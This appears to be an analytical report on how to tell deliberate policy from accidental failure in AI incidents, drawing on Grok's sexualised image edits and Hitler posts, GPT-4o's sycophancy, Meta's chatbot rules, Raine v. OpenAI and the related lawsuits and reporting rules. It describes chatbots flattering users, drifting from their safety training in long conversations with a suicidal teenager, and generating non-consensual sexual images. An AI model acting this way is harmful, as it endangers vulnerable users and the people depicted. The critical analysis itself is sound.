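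New Mexico claims that Grok produced sexual images of children unprompted. If a user makes an innocent request and gets such an image, the user hasn't misused Grok. That would be an accidental failure, probably caused by the training data or a missing filter. It would also be reckless if managers knew about the problem and released the product anyway.

### The company's defence

The company says that protecting children is "non-negotiable" and calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent, whether real or AI-generated. According to its statement of 23 November, the people who tried to make such material with Grok Imagine deliberately broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". When some succeeded, it says, it "acted promptly" to tighten the protections, and it keeps adjusting them as abusers change tactics. It also says that programs called classifiers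 check every prompt and every generated image for forbidden content, and that it takes action against offenders' accounts and notifies the police.

Users bear some of the responsibility, since anyone who asked for a sexual picture of a child did something terrible and, in many places, criminal. xAI met a group of attorneys general in January to discuss its efforts, and Pennsylvania's attorney general called its willingness to listen encouraging. But California's attorney general told Reuters in February that xAI had deflected responsibility.

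xAI's record of reporting offenders is mixed. From 2025 on, it sent more than 135,000 reports to the CyberTipline, an American clearing house for suspected child exploitation, but fewer than 13,500 initially contained enough information for investigators to act on, according to Oregon's complaint. Oregon also cites a rise in reports from xAI and X together, from 116,850 in December 2025 to 220,234 in January 2026, as evidence of poor safeguards, though the companies could equally have been looking harder. The low share of usable reports is harder to excuse, because investigators need enough information to help a child.

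The claim about aggressive circumvention is the weakest part of the defence, at least for the winter. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Grok made these images "on command in a public feed". About 65% of the pictures in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate were sexualised. With so many getting through, xAI probably had no effective rule against most of them. Pictures that appeared to show children made up about 0.5%, which is more consistent with a safeguard that some users got around, though nobody outside the company knows how many requests Grok refused.

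The statement is about explicit images of minors and of real people, but many sexualised pictures are not explicit. X announced its limit on images of people in revealing clothing only in mid-January. Users who asked for such pictures before then may have behaved vilely, but they probably were not evading any restriction.

The company describes its classifiers in the present tense and does not say when it introduced them, so Oregon's allegation that Grok was released without adequate filters could be true even if the current ones are good.

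### Bad intentions and easy tools

Grok's sexualised images are hard to classify because the user supplies the harmful intent, while the developer decides how easy it is to act on. Hoffmann often could not tell misuse from harm by design in the incidents she sorted. An app that exists only to make fake nudes is a clear case of harm by design, but Grok is a general assistant that also made them, very easily and in enormous numbers.

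A tool's design affects how many people misuse it, even though makers of general tools are not usually to blame for every use. People have long made fake nudes with ordinary photo-editing software, and few would sue its makers, but the skill and time required put most people off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one user in 50 would ask for a nude picture of an acquaintance if it took a single sentence, but only one in 10,000 would if it took an evening's work. SpaceX reported about 117 million monthly users of Grok's AI features in March 2026. Among that many people, about 2.3 million would misuse the easy tool and about 12,000 would misuse the difficult one. All of them would have acted freely and wrongly, but the developer's design would explain nearly all of the difference between the two numbers.

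Grok also differed from a photo editor in that it made each picture itself and published it from its own account, often under the victim's post. Evelyn Douek, discussing Meta, distinguished between letting a user post something vile and producing it. That distinction therefore counts against xAI too.

Grok's sexualised images seem to have been both a design choice and misuse by users. xAI chose who could edit whose photos and which edits Grok would make, and the flood of sexualised edits followed from those choices. That makes it a policy incident, even if nobody at the company wanted the harm. xAI was also at least negligent about the pictures of children, because it was obvious that users would submit photos of children to a tool that undresses strangers on request.

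### Evidence that would separate misuse from recklessness

Grok's request logs would be the best evidence, because they would show how many of the pictures came from plain requests and how many came from users who had first tried to get past a refusal. The company's account would be much more credible if most of the pictures of children came from determined attempts at evasion. It would be less credible if a plain request was usually enough, since users would have had little to circumvent.

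It also matters whether xAI removed safeguards or never had them. Virginia alleges that xAI "stripped out" protections, while Oregon mostly alleges that it failed to provide them. Vergnolle writes that the guardrails "were removed, or never built". Someone who removes a working filter has to decide that the product is better without it, but a filter may be missing only because nobody got round to building it. That is easier to believe of a company whose safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025. The changes xAI made when it moved image editing from its separate app to X would be especially revealing, because it had previously made real photos harder to use.

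Test results and internal warnings from before December 2025 would show whether anyone foresaw the harm, and approval records would show whether the people who launched the feature had read them. X's risk assessments suggest that the company may not have looked for it. EU law requires X to assess the risks of its service, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok, and one classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". Leaving Grok out could be honest neglect, but a company may also omit a risk from its reports to avoid a record of having known about it.

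Outsiders need fewer internal documents to judge xAI's conduct in early January. The pictures were public and governments were complaining, yet xAI kept the tools running for paying users. According to the Consumer Federation of America, Musk treated the matter as a joke. This looks like recklessness unless the company can show that it was working on a fix and had no quick way to switch off the editing of real people's photos. Vergnolle also notes that French prosecutors suspect something more serious, that Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value. If they could prove this, "recklessness" would be too mild a word, because the company's owner would have wanted the scandal.

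## How can outsiders and courts tell which kind of incident it was?

Outsiders rarely see a developer's request logs, approval records or internal warnings, so they usually have to infer the cause of an incident from what the developer did before and after it. The severity of the chatbot's bad answers doesn't help much, because a bad rule and a botched training run can produce the same words. Six questions are more useful, because their answers will probably differ between a policy incident and an accidental failure.

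### Six tests and how they mislead

A rule written beforehand that permits the behaviour is the most direct evidence of a policy, because a training fault doesn't produce a document authorising its results. But the rule people find may not be the one that caused the behaviour. Many people blamed Grok's praise of Hitler on the line xAI had published two days earlier, but the revived instructions were the more likely cause. The absence of a written rule proves even less, since a manager can ask for the behaviour in a meeting.

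Warnings show what the developer knew, and who overruled them shows how far up the company the knowledge went. They are weak evidence of the cause, because staff can warn about a bug as easily as about a deliberate policy. Specific warnings deserve more weight than general ones, but any warning is easy to overrate after an incident. If safety staff object to nine launches in ten, we learn almost nothing from an objection before a disaster, and journalists and lawyers will naturally quote the one that came true.

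If the behaviour broke the developer's published standard, probably nobody ordered it. This evidence is stronger if the developer also trains and tests for the standard, because publishing one takes little effort. A company's internal standard may differ from its public one, as Meta's did on minors, and the internal one is then the better guide to its policy.

The fix can indicate what the developer thinks went wrong. Deleting a sentence from the rules suggests a bad rule, and retraining a model or reversing a software update suggests a fault. But developers in a hurry use whatever tool is fastest. OpenAI first responded to GPT-4o's flattery by editing the system prompt, though it later traced the fault to training. A deletion may also be a concession to public anger, as it may have been when xAI removed its published line on the day of the Hitler posts and then restored it.

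Recurrence matters because even careful developers have accidents, but they should not keep having the same one. If the behaviour returns after the developer knows about it, either the repair failed or the developer has decided to tolerate it. It is hard, however, to decide what counts as the same behaviour. Grok's praise of Hitler did not return after July 2025, but its political slant did, and if the category is as broad as "Grok said something offensive", any new offensive output would count as a recurrence.

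Whether the developer profited is the test that people most often misuse. A developer that profits from a behaviour has a motive to choose it, but it also has less reason to notice a fault that happens to be profitable. Suppose ten accidental faults reach a product, five raising usage and five lowering it. The company will quickly find the five that lower it, so most of the faults that remain will be profitable even though nobody intended them. How a developer responds when fixing the fault would reduce its profits is more informative.

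### The tests applied to four cases

The written rule, the published standard and the fix mainly help show whether the developer chose the behaviour. Warnings help show how much it knew about the harm, and recurrence and gain help a little with both questions.

| Test | Grok's posts, July 2025 | Meta's rules | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Grok's images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule beforehand? | Yes, to be unafraid of giving offence; none to praise Hitler | Yes, with examples | No | Allegedly, to "assume good intent"; unknown whether it governed images |
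| Warnings, and who overruled them? | Unknown | Yes; Zuckerberg allegedly, which Meta disputes | Yes, though how specific is disputed; names unknown | Alleged; dates unknown |
| Broke the developer's own standard? | Yes, by xAI's account | Its public policies, yes; its internal rules, no | Yes, clearly | For images of children, yes by its account; otherwise unclear |
| Rule deleted or fault repaired? | Both, though xAI restored the published line | Rule deleted | Fault repaired, by returning to an older version | Neither; the company added new limits |
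| Did it recur? | The Hitler posts, no; the slant, yes | Continued after press reports in April 2025; since August 2025 unknown | A milder form remained | Allegedly continued in the separate app and website |
| Did the developer gain? | No obvious gain | Probably, in engagement; amount unknown | Yes in A/B tests, but OpenAI gave it up | Allegedly, in users and subscriptions; amount unknown |

Meta's rules are the closest to a clear case of deliberate policy. The main evidence against that reading is a public policy that the company admits it enforced inconsistently. The GPT-4o incident looks accidental on the rows about rules and standards, but much less so on the rows about warnings and gain, which are more relevant to the decision to release the model.

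Adding the answers up into a score would be a mistake, because a single well-documented rule should outweigh several weak signs of motive. Sources also matter, since much of the evidence about Grok's images comes from states that are suing the company.

### Why the evidence is uneven

Rules are easier for outsiders to find than training faults. Rules are written down, so an employee can leak them, a court can order the company to hand them over, and anyone can quote them. A training fault lies in the weights given to reward signals or in millions of examples, and few people outside the company could recognise it even if they had the files. Most of what the public knows about GPT-4o's training therefore comes from OpenAI's own post-mortem. Developers have an interest in what such accounts say, since experiments on apology and denial suggest that a company's explanation affects how much people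 continue to trust it.

This penalises companies that write things down. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the scandal of May 2025, which was an improvement, and Virginia now quotes published prompts against it. Meta's standards contained worked examples that critics could easily condemn. A rival that left the same decisions to individual contractors might have had an equally bad chatbot but no document for critics to quote.

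In an example with invented numbers, two developers are each 50% likely to have chosen some bad behaviour. When the first developer chooses a behaviour, it writes a rule 90% of the time, while the second does so only 20% of the time. Half of all such rules eventually leak. If no rule comes to light, the chance that the first developer chose the behaviour falls to about 35%, but the chance for the second falls only to about 47%. The absence of a known rule is therefore very weak evidence against a deliberate choice when the developer rarely writes its rules down.

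Outsiders should therefore compare companies using the same kind of document, and record "unknown" for any company whose document nobody has seen. Courts can do somewhat better, because they can compel disclosure and question witnesses under oath. They can also penalise a company that destroys evidence, but they have much less power over a company that never created any.

### How US law grades fault

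American courts sort harmful products and conduct into several categories, mostly under state law, rather than asking whether an incident was a policy or an accident. The categories differ in how much the injured person must prove about the company's state of mind.

A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design. The usual example is a bottle that explodes because of a flaw in the glass. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care, so the injured person does not have to prove that anyone was at fault.

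A product has a design defect when the company built it as planned but the plan was unsafe. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. In California, a plaintiff can win by showing that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A plaintiff there can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This second rule suits AI cases because the company has most of the evidence.

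Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. In 1947, Judge Learned Hand expressed this as a formula in which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a test for sycophancy costs $200,000 and skipping it creates a 5% chance of a $10 million harm. P × L is then $500,000, so a reasonable company would run the test. The formula is hard to apply to a new technology because nobody knows P precisely.

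A wilful violation is a breach of a statute by someone who knew or, under some statutes, should have known what they were doing. It often carries a fixed penalty for each breach. Punitive damages are meant to punish the defendant. To win them in California, the plaintiff must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence. Malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. To punish a corporation, the plaintiff must also connect that state of mind to an officer, director or managing agent, so it matters a great deal who overruled a warning. In the best-known case, jurors heard that Ford knew from its own crash tests that the Pinto's fuel tank was dangerous. In 1978 the jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, which the judge cut to $3.5 million.

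The legal categories of product defect do not match the distinction between policy incidents and accidental failures. The Grok posts of July 2025 look a little like a manufacturing defect, since the prompt that reached the model was not the one xAI had meant to send. GPT-4o's flattery was an accident of training, but every user got the same flawed model, so a court would probably treat it as a design defect. A company can be liable for a design defect even if it did not want or notice the behaviour that caused the harm. It therefore cannot defeat the basic claim by calling the incident an accident, although doing so may help a good deal against punitive damages.

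Whether a chatbot is a product is less settled, because courts have often treated software as a service and its output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it.

### How Raine v. OpenAI turns a failure into a design choice

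Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in a San Francisco court that August. On the day the suit became public, OpenAI published a statement on how ChatGPT handles people in distress. The company said its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". This describes an accidental failure, because the model drifted over a long conversation from the behavior OpenAI had trained it to show.

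The Raines reject that reading in their complaint. They call the death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices" and base their case on decisions that OpenAI undoubtedly made. OpenAI gave GPT-4o a memory and a warm, human manner, which allegedly encouraged Adam to depend on it. OpenAI's monitoring allegedly flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, but nothing stopped the conversations. OpenAI also allegedly compressed the model's safety testing into a week to launch before a Google announcement in May 2024. On this view, even if the safeguards weakened by accident, OpenAI chose to release a product in which that could be fatal.

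As with OpenAI's choice of reward signals, a failure is not a policy just because a decision contributed to it. Choosing to give a chatbot a memory is very different from choosing what it says to a suicidal teenager. The argument that a failure was policy is much stronger when the plaintiff can identify a specific alternative, such as ending or handing over a conversation after repeated flags, and show that the company had the means to adopt it.

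The Raines amended their complaint in October 2025 to add an allegation about OpenAI's written rules. OpenAI's earlier guidelines had instructed the model to refuse to discuss self-harm. According to the amended complaint, OpenAI replaced this in May 2024 with an instruction to keep the conversation going, and in February 2025 it moved suicide from its list of prohibited content to a list of subjects needing extra care. The family now alleged intentional misconduct, which is more serious than their original claim. If the allegation is right, part of the case is a policy incident. That would not prove OpenAI was indifferent to the danger, because a chatbot that ends the conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide may leave that person more alone than before.

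In its answer, filed in November 2025, OpenAI denies that it caused the death. It attributes any harm to Adam's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, among other things. It says that he got around the safeguards, that the terms of use barred him from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent or for self-harm, and that he had already had suicidal thoughts for years. It also says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

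The last two points are serious, since the family has to prove that the product caused the death, and the referrals suggest that the safeguards had some effect. The claim of "unforeseeable" is much harder to accept, because a company that writes rules on how its model should talk about suicide has foreseen that people will raise the subject, and OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT.

The same death thus appears as an accidental failure in OpenAI's public statement, a design choice in the complaint, and misuse in OpenAI's answer. The complaint and the answer are opening positions, not findings of fact, and no jury had heard the evidence for either when OpenAI filed its answer.

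### The verdict and the settlement against Meta

Courts have gone further with Meta, though mostly over social media. On 24 March 2026, after a trial of nearly seven weeks, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had violated the state's Unfair Practices Act. The jurors agreed that the company had made false or misleading statements and had taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience (Fortune, 2026). They also found that it had acted wilfully, according to MLex, a legal news service. They counted 37,500 violations for deception and 37,500 for unconscionable practices, at the maximum of $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The state had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico*.

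*State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing by the New Mexico Department of Justice, lists the main allegations as deceptive statements about safety, recommendation algorithms that steered minors towards harm, a lack of effective age checks, and addictive design. None of these is about chatbots, so the verdict was not a judgment on Meta's chatbot rules, even though the emails about romantic companions became public through the same lawsuit. The jury's finding of wilfulness is some evidence of how Meta treats warnings in general, but it does not show who wanted the passage on romance with children.

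AI chatbots became part of the case at the remedies stage. On 6 August, after a second phase without a jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta's platforms were a public nuisance and ordered the company to pay another $567 million. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) lists restrictions on AI chatbots among his measures, along with a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18. Meta said it would appeal against both the verdict and the ruling.

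The ruling also shows that a finding of intent does not always determine the remedy. *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (Volack and Zahn, 2026) reports that Biedscheid found Meta had intentionally used endless scrolling, autoplay and similar features. Yet he did not restrict scrolling or autoplay. *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* (Hendrix, 2026) quotes his explanation that the whole industry uses such features, that restricting only Meta's might unreasonably damage its business, and that an order might conflict with free-speech law and Section 230.

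Section 230 is a federal law that protects online platforms from liability for what their users post. Plaintiffs can often get around it by blaming the company's own design, which affects how they describe a case. New Mexico deliberately avoided suing Meta as a publisher, and the highest court in Massachusetts ruled in April 2026 that the law does not automatically bar claims about design, according to *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement With Meta That Requires Design Changes* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2026). Lawyers therefore have a good reason to call something a design choice whether or not anyone chose it, so the phrase's appearance in a complaint is weak evidence about the cause.

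The larger settlement, reached on 26 August 2026 in the second week of a federal trial in California, resolved most states' claims. New Mexico and Florida stayed out, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University noted, and Texas made a separate agreement. In *Unpacking Meta's Massive Settlement with State Attorneys General*, Calvert (2026) writes that the states alleged Meta had deceived the public about risks, built features that induce compulsive use, and collected data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. Meta may pay more than $17 billion over ten years, but less than $13 billion if Google and TikTok do not accept similar terms. A federal judge approved the settlement.

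Those three groups of claims did not include chatbots, and the terms listed in the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) cover time limits, notifications, age checks and similar measures. The parties settled mid-trial, so there was also no verdict on whether Meta had designed its apps to be addictive. The states may well turn to chatbots next. *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (Whitford and Miller, 2026) quotes Colorado's attorney general as saying that day that chatbots "pose a comparable concern".

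A much smaller Meta settlement did concern a chatbot. The conservative activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta for defamation because Meta AI had falsely called him a white nationalist, and the company settled in August 2025. Legal Reader's *Anti-DEI Conservative Settles Defamation Lawsuit with Meta* (2025) reports that he agreed to advise Meta on reducing false statements and political bias. The false claim looks like an ordinary hallucination, so the settlement probably arose from an accidental failure, though it gave him a say in policy.

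### Do incident reports have to explain the cause?

Mandatory reports could reduce the dependence on leaks and lawsuits. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies sign voluntarily as a way of complying with the EU's AI Act, comes closest to requiring the information needed to tell deliberate policy from accidental failure. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, a signatory that reports a serious incident must give the chain of events, the harm, the model's involvement, its corrective actions and a root cause analysis. The summary does not list intent among the required items. The first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and the final one within 60 days of the company resolving the incident.

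An honest root cause analysis would usually distinguish a bad rule from a training fault. But it need not reveal whether anyone objected to the rule or who overruled them, so a regulator could learn that a policy caused the incident without learning whether the company was negligent or reckless. The code also covers only companies that sign it. OpenAI signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

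California's SB 53, a law on the most capable AI models signed in September 2025, requires less. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours of discovering an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law as signed does not require developers to report a root cause or anything about intent. Its definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow, covering such things as injuries from stolen model weights or from a loss of control, and catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. None of the four cases in the table would plausibly have qualified.

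One reason not to ask about intent in incident reports is that people will not volunteer them to an agency that may fine them for what they admit. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines reporting in nine safety-critical industries, including aviation, nuclear power and medicine. Some systems exist so that everyone can learn from mistakes, others so that regulators can hold someone responsible. Few do both, because the two aims tend to require opposite designs. Wei and Heim suggest that separate systems may be necessary. For AI, this might mean one channel for protected reports from engineers about faults, and another, with powers to investigate, for complaints that a company ignored warnings. Questions about intent would belong in the second channel.

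### Who ends up answering for AI harms?

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) found little sign that companies explain themselves more often when everyone knows they built the system. They analysed all 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database as of March 2025, together with 4,743 reports. In 45% of the incidents, the same organisation had both built and deployed the system, which leaves the least doubt about whom to ask. But these made up only 33% of the 48 incidents for which the database's editors had recorded a response. Incidents in which nobody knew who had built or deployed the system were 9.4% of the total, but 29% of those with a response.

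That comparison is less damning than it seems. Editors were supposed to tag official statements from developers and deployers, but they also tagged reactions from victims, schools and legislators. When nobody knows who made a deepfake, only reactions of the second kind are possible, so the comparison is partly between public outcry and corporate accountability. The database also relies on news stories, mostly in English, and is not a representative sample.

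The quality of the responses is a stronger finding. Of 163 reports tagged as responses, only five were official, proactive statements from the organisation responsible. Many of the rest were remarks that journalists or regulators had obtained by asking, and these often blamed a third party or the user. When a program for predicting sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised, the developer pointed out that customers could adjust it themselves. Even the five official statements, which include Microsoft's on Tay and Google's on Gemini, expressed an intention to learn without explaining what the company had learned. (Raghavan's fuller account of Gemini was a separate statement.)

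The data end a few weeks before OpenAI's post-mortem on GPT-4o, which looks unusually informative compared with these examples. If most developers say nothing useful about their faults, the few well-documented accidental failures come from the more forthcoming companies and may be a poor guide to failures at other companies.

Richards and colleagues did not sort incidents by intent, so their work doesn't show whether companies answer more readily for accidents than for policies. Companies' responses seemed to depend on who had been harmed and whether a regulator had authority over the case. When regulators or courts could apply existing law, large technology companies had to respond. Otherwise, companies gave users a short acknowledgement or switched the feature off for a while. Organisations may get a stronger response than individual users, though the evidence is only a few cases. Microsoft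 wrote a blog post after its chatbot Tay abused the public, but opened a formal inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation.

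## What does each kind of incident show about a developer's values?

In this section, a developer's "values" means how much weight it will give to people's safety the next time safety conflicts with growth, cost or speed. A company can have values in this sense without having feelings. Users and regulators often want to know what those values are, while courts decide the narrower question of whether a company is liable for a particular harm. The common view that policy incidents reveal a developer's values and accidental failures don't is roughly right, but what an incident reveals also depends heavily on what the developer knew and how often a more careful one would have made the same choice.

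### From a choice to a value

The argument has four steps:

1. A developer that chooses a rule accepts the costs it expects in return for the benefits it expects.
2. A developer that gave users' safety a lot of weight would seldom accept a serious danger to them for a modest benefit.
3. So a developer that knowingly made such an exchange probably gives their safety little weight.
4. Nobody chooses a fault, so a fault involves no such exchange. It mainly shows what the developer failed to control.

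Economists reason similarly when they infer what people want from what they buy, which they call revealed preference. Sometimes one can even calculate a price. In the reckless version of the invented lender, suppose the forty-word limit saves $30,000 a year and the manager, having read the tester's report, expects it to make ten borrowers lose their homes. By launching anyway, he shows that keeping one borrower in their home is worth less than $3,000 to him.

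The calculation fails if no tester asked about arrears. The manager then gives the same instruction and the same ten families lose their homes, but he isn't weighing homes against money, because he doesn't know any homes are at stake. Google's setting for Gemini was a policy in this weaker sense. Unless somebody at Google foresaw the false history, the setting shows that the company wanted varied pictures, but little about what it would have sacrificed to get them. An incident reveals a developer's values only if the developer knowingly gave up one thing for another, which is more likely in a policy incident than in an accident.

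### How far an incident should change someone's opinion

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence, makes the argument more precise. All the numbers in this example are invented. Of 1,000 developers, 200 are indifferent, meaning they give users' safety little weight, and the other 800 are careful. Before any incident, the probability that a randomly chosen developer is indifferent is therefore 0.2.

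Over a few years, half of the 200 indifferent developers have a policy incident, but only 5% of the 800 careful ones do, so an indifferent developer is ten times as likely to have one. In total, 100 indifferent developers and 40 careful ones have a policy incident. If all we know about a developer is that it had a policy incident, the probability that it is indifferent is 100 out of 140, or about 0.71.

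Accidents are more evenly spread. Indifferent developers have more of them because they spend less on testing, but careful developers have plenty too. If 60% of the indifferent and 40% of the careful have one, that makes 120 and 320 developers, and the probability rises only from 0.2 to about 0.27. It would take six independent accidents to raise it as far as a single policy incident does. (Accidents at the same company are seldom independent, since one bad habit can cause several.)

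Outsiders usually can't be sure whether an incident was policy or an accident. Someone who is 70% sure it was policy should take a weighted average of the two estimates, 0.7 × 0.71 + 0.3 × 0.27, which is about 0.58. The 70% has to come from evidence about the incident, such as a leaked rule. A critic counts his distrust twice if he calls an incident policy because he already distrusts the company, and then distrusts the company more because the incident was policy.

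The 5% matters most. It is how often a developer that cares about safety would still choose a rule like this one, and most arguments about what a policy incident shows are about how large that number is.

### One dishonest act and one incompetent act

Psychologists who study how people make similar judgments about each other distinguish competence violations, which are breaches of trust attributed to a lack of skill, from integrity violations, which are attributed to a lack of principle. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) asked 200 students, most of them in graduate business courses, to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a job interview in which the recruiter said she had heard that the applicant once filed a tax return understating a client's capital gains. In one version, the applicant had allegedly done this because she didn't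 know the tax code well enough, and in the other, on purpose. The applicant then either took responsibility, apologised and promised that it would not happen again, or denied the allegation and blamed office politics. The students rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

| Accusation | Response | Perceived integrity | Willingness to hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance of the tax code | Apology | 5.32 | 4.56 |
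| Ignorance of the tax code | Denial | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Deliberate understatement | Apology | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Deliberate understatement | Denial | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Apologizing repaired trust better than denial when the applicant was accused of incompetence, but denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. Much of the damage came before she replied. In a separate pilot study with 71 students, accusing her of ignorance lowered her average integrity rating from 5.32 to 3.51, while accusing her of acting intentionally lowered it from 5.11 to 2.14.

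Kim and colleagues attribute this to what people infer from a single act. A skilled accountant may do poor work when she lacks time or motivation, so people learn little about her skill from one bad return. If she apologises, she admits nothing very damaging and promises better work. But people tend to believe that an honest accountant would never falsify a return, and that a dishonest one will behave honestly whenever someone is watching. One fraud therefore seems to prove that she is dishonest, and years of honest returns afterwards don't change people's minds. If she apologises for fraud, she confirms the fact that people treat as decisive.

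The same reasoning applies in the example of the 1,000 developers, where the 5% represents a belief that careful developers hardly ever choose harmful rules. The experiment is evidence that people hold such beliefs, but not that the beliefs are true, and they may be too strict for ordinary misconduct. *You are fair, but I expect you to also behave unfairly* proposes that for moderate moral traits, people readily expect a good person to behave badly now and then. A rule that makes a chatbot somewhat ruder is surely closer to occasional unfairness than to tax fraud, so one such rule should count for less as evidence about the developer's values.

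In a second experiment, with 444 students, a licensing board investigated the accusation after the interview and ruled on it. When the board found the applicant guilty of a deliberate offence, her integrity rating was 2.72 if she had denied it and 2.63 if she had apologised, so lying did not lower that rating. But students were less willing to hire her if she had lied (2.82) than if she had apologised (4.07). When the charge was only ignorance, a false denial did far more harm to her integrity rating, which was 2.62 after a denial, about as low as for the deliberate offence, and 4.60 after an apology.

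People may judge a company differently from a job applicant, but *The path dependence of organizational reputation* (Mishina, Block and Mannor, 2012) suggests that they also assess an organisation's capabilities and character separately. *Denial outperforms apology in repairing organizational trust despite strong evidence of guilt* (Fuoli, van de Weijer and Paradis, 2017) reports an experiment on an integrity violation by a company. In it, 282 students in Sweden were given mock newspaper articles about an invented energy firm whose executives had allegedly bribed foreign officials on the firm's instructions. The evidence was weak in some versions, while in others a hidden camera had filmed an official taking a bribe from one of the executives.

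With weak evidence, the firm's integrity rating was 3.59 after a denial and 2.44 after an apology. The researchers had expected the film to reverse this, but denial still scored higher, 3.16 to 2.43. The film did remove most of denial's advantage in the students' willingness to rely on the firm. On average, the students found the film strong but not conclusive, which may be why denial still led on integrity. The experiment measured only first reactions, and a denial could look much worse a year later, when investigators have finished.

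Earlier research on corporate crises mostly favoured apologies. Fuoli and colleagues point out that this research was largely about accidents, such as plane crashes and faulty products, for which the results with the accountant would also favour an apology.

### What a company gains by calling a policy an accident

A company that has to admit something will usually prefer to admit a mistake. After an apology, the students rated the accountant's integrity at 5.32 if they had heard she was ignorant and 2.73 if they had heard she was dishonest, although the tax return was the same. Kurt Dirks, who worked on the experiments, said in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, a Washington University in St. Louis news article about them, that many violations are "ambiguous enough to be framed in multiple ways". The article gives the example of Ken Lay, the former chairman of the energy company Enron,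 who answered fraud charges by claiming incompetence and said he had been unaware of what his subordinates were doing.

The same incentive appears in the invented numbers. If a company persuades an observer who was 70% sure that a deliberate policy caused the incident to be only 20% sure, the observer's probability that the company is indifferent falls from 0.58 to 0.36, even though the company treats its users no differently.

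Blaming the software can also help a company. Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, told people that an investment firm had lost its customers' money. Those told that an algorithm had made the error rated the firm at 4.55, while those told that a manager had made it rated the firm at 3.63. When there was no error, relying on algorithms rather than staff made no significant difference to the rating. In another experiment, a retailer had called COVID-19 the "Chinese virus" in a charity campaign. Participants gave an average of 21 cents through the retailer if an algorithm had designed the advertisement, and 8 cents if managers had.

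People blame a company less for an algorithm's error than for an employee's, which Srinivasan and Abi attribute to people seeing algorithms as less able to intend anything, and so as less responsible. The difference shrinks when the algorithm has human features, learns from data or interacts with customers. All three are usually true of chatbots, so a developer probably gains less from blaming its model than an investment firm gains from blaming its trading software.

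These experiments didn't test quite what a developer does when it calls a policy an accident, because the developer admits the act but denies the intention. Meta did something like this when it called its examples on children "erroneous" (perhaps truthfully). The idea that such a claim helps is inferred from related results. If the results with the accountant apply to companies, a company that made a deliberate choice has fairly little to lose by denying it, because people would rate its integrity about the same if it were found out as if it had confessed. A company that really had an accident should admit it quickly.

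All of these figures measure perception. The accountant was an actress reading a script, so people's ratings of her can't show whether they judge character correctly. A company's choice of words also reveals little about its character, since a developer that had a real accident would call it an accident too. Details that outsiders can check are better evidence because they are harder to invent. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, warn that treating an algorithm as the responsible party can shield the engineers and executives whose decisions shaped it. They want investigators to treat public anger at an AI system as a clue and trace it back to those decisions.

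### Rules that serve a defensible value

A developer may choose a risky rule because it cares about something other than profit, such as open expression or the freedom of adults to decide for themselves. xAI's line about politically incorrect claims may reflect a belief that a chatbot shouldn't suppress a well-supported statement just because it offends someone. Zuckerberg reportedly wanted adults to be free to have racier conversations. Some people who hold these views care a great deal about users.

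In effect, this objection is that the 5% is too low. If 25% of careful developers would choose such a rule, a policy incident is only twice as likely at an indifferent developer as at a careful one. The incident then raises the probability of indifference from 0.2 to 0.33, which is not much more than an accident does. So for rules that reasonable people defend, the difference between policy and accident is rather weak evidence about a developer's values.

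But a developer can cite a value to defend only the parts of a policy that serve it. The freedom of adults is a reason to let a chatbot flirt with adults, but not with an eight-year-old. It doesn't justify Grok's edits of strangers' photos either, because the people in the photos hadn't agreed to them. It also matters whether the developer could have served the same value at less risk, as xAI could have by blocking such edits of real people's photos. If an easy safeguard would have done that, the developer can't cite the value to defend leaving it out.

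### Decisions by one leader

According to employees, Zuckerberg, or managers invoking him, overruled Meta's safety staff on romantic chatbots. It seems unfair to those staff to say that Meta gave children's safety little weight, when perhaps only one man in a company of many thousands did.

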